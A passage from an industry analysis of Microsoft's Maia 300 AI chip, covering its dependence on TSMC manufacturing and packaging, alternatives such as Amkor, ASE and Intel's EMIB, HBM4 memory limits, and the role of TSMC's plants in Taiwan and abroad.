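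华尔街见闻 expects ASE and its subsidiary SPIL to increase their capacity for CoWoS-like packaging from 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month during 2027, and Amkor to go from 20,000 to 30,000. Together they could then process enough wafers for a million Maia 300s in less than a month. Most of this capacity will go to customers who have already booked it, especially AMD. Microsoft would also have to test whether packages from a second company were as reliable as TSMC's, and it may not have time to do so for a 2027 chip.

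Intel offers a different packaging method, called EMIB, which uses small silicon bridges in the substrate, only where chips need to connect, instead of a large interposer. 华尔街见闻 reports that EMIB uses a fifth to a third as much silicon as CoWoS and costs 30% to 50% less per package. James considers EMIB the only credible second source and writes that Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028.

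华尔街见闻 reported in July that EMIB-T, the newer version of EMIB, had a yield of more than 90%, but Chang wrote in October that it faced a yield challenge and that Google's next TPU was late. Switching Maia 300 to EMIB would also require a new package design, so Intel is more useful as an option for later Maia chips. That option could still give Microsoft more leverage in negotiations with TSMC.

TSMC said in July that its wafer business benefits when rivals package its chips, because customers can then use more wafers than TSMC could package alone, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC also has a $2 billion manufacturing partnership with GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* describes the deal as part of TSMC's plans for packaging and other work after the wafer stage.

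### A different designer but the same manufacturer

Replacing Nvidia's GPUs with Maia would give Microsoft control over the design, but Microsoft would still depend on TSMC and the three memory makers. It would also depend on them if it bought AMD's GPUs or used OpenAI's chip designs. Wei said in October that all the companies in the AI field were working with TSMC. The reported Intel order for a Maia chip would be an exception, but it wouldn't apply to Maia 300.

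Replacing Rubins with Maia 300s would not free up much memory or packaging either, because Rubin gets more bandwidth from the same amount of HBM4. To match a million Rubins on decode limited by memory bandwidth, Microsoft would need about 1.2 million Maia 300s, and therefore 22% more memory stacks. It would need even more for prefill, where Rubin has a much larger lead in arithmetic. If the shortage of HBM4 or packaging limits the whole industry, shifting supply from Nvidia to Maia could slightly reduce the total computing power available.

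Maia spreads some of the risk. A design fault at Nvidia wouldn't affect Maia, and a problem with TSMC's 2-nanometre process would stop Maia 300 but not Rubin, which uses the 3-nanometre process. A 3-nanometre problem could stop both, because Maia 300's input-output chiplets use that process too. But Microsoft also takes on a risk that Nvidia normally carries. When Microsoft buys GPUs, Nvidia has already reserved the wafers, packaging and memory. With Maia, Microsoft has to make sure all three are available at the right time, and it may have to pay for them even if the chip is late.

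An earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan could interrupt supplies of both chips. The memory makers would also be partly exposed, because SK Hynix announced in 2024 that TSMC would make the base chips for its HBM4.

### What the plants outside Taiwan change

TSMC's new foreign plants will add little capacity for Maia 300 in 2027. TSMC is expanding 2-nanometre production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, both in Taiwan. Its second factory in Arizona is for 3-nanometre chips, and Wei expects volume production there to begin in the third quarter of 2027. That factory could in principle make Maia 300's input-output chiplets, but wafers take three to four months to make, so few would be ready in time for racks installed that year. The computing chiplets would still come from Taiwan.

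AsiaAI.FYI notes that TSMC may have to send some of the wafers it makes in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. As long as it does, a factory in the US protects Microsoft against the loss of a wafer plant in Taiwan but not against the loss of the packaging lines there. Amkor and GlobalFoundries could help close this gap if they can package complex accelerators in the US in large numbers.

TSMC's foreign plants matter more over the longer term. The company plans to make 3-nanometre chips at its second Japanese factory from 2028 and is considering Texas for another American site. It is also discussing the use of Terafab, a chip factory project of Elon Musk's companies, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to operate any shared plant. According to Statementdog's account of the January call, much of the 2-nanometre capacity will eventually be in the US, though Taiwan will remain the main base.

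Over the next several years, TSMC intends to build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad, so about 70% of the new plants will be in Taiwan. Foreign production also costs more. TSMC expects it to reduce gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the next few years, compared with almost 2 points in 2026. Customers may pay part of that cost. In return, Microsoft would have a better chance of getting some chips if production in Taiwan stopped, though it would still be buying them from TSMC.
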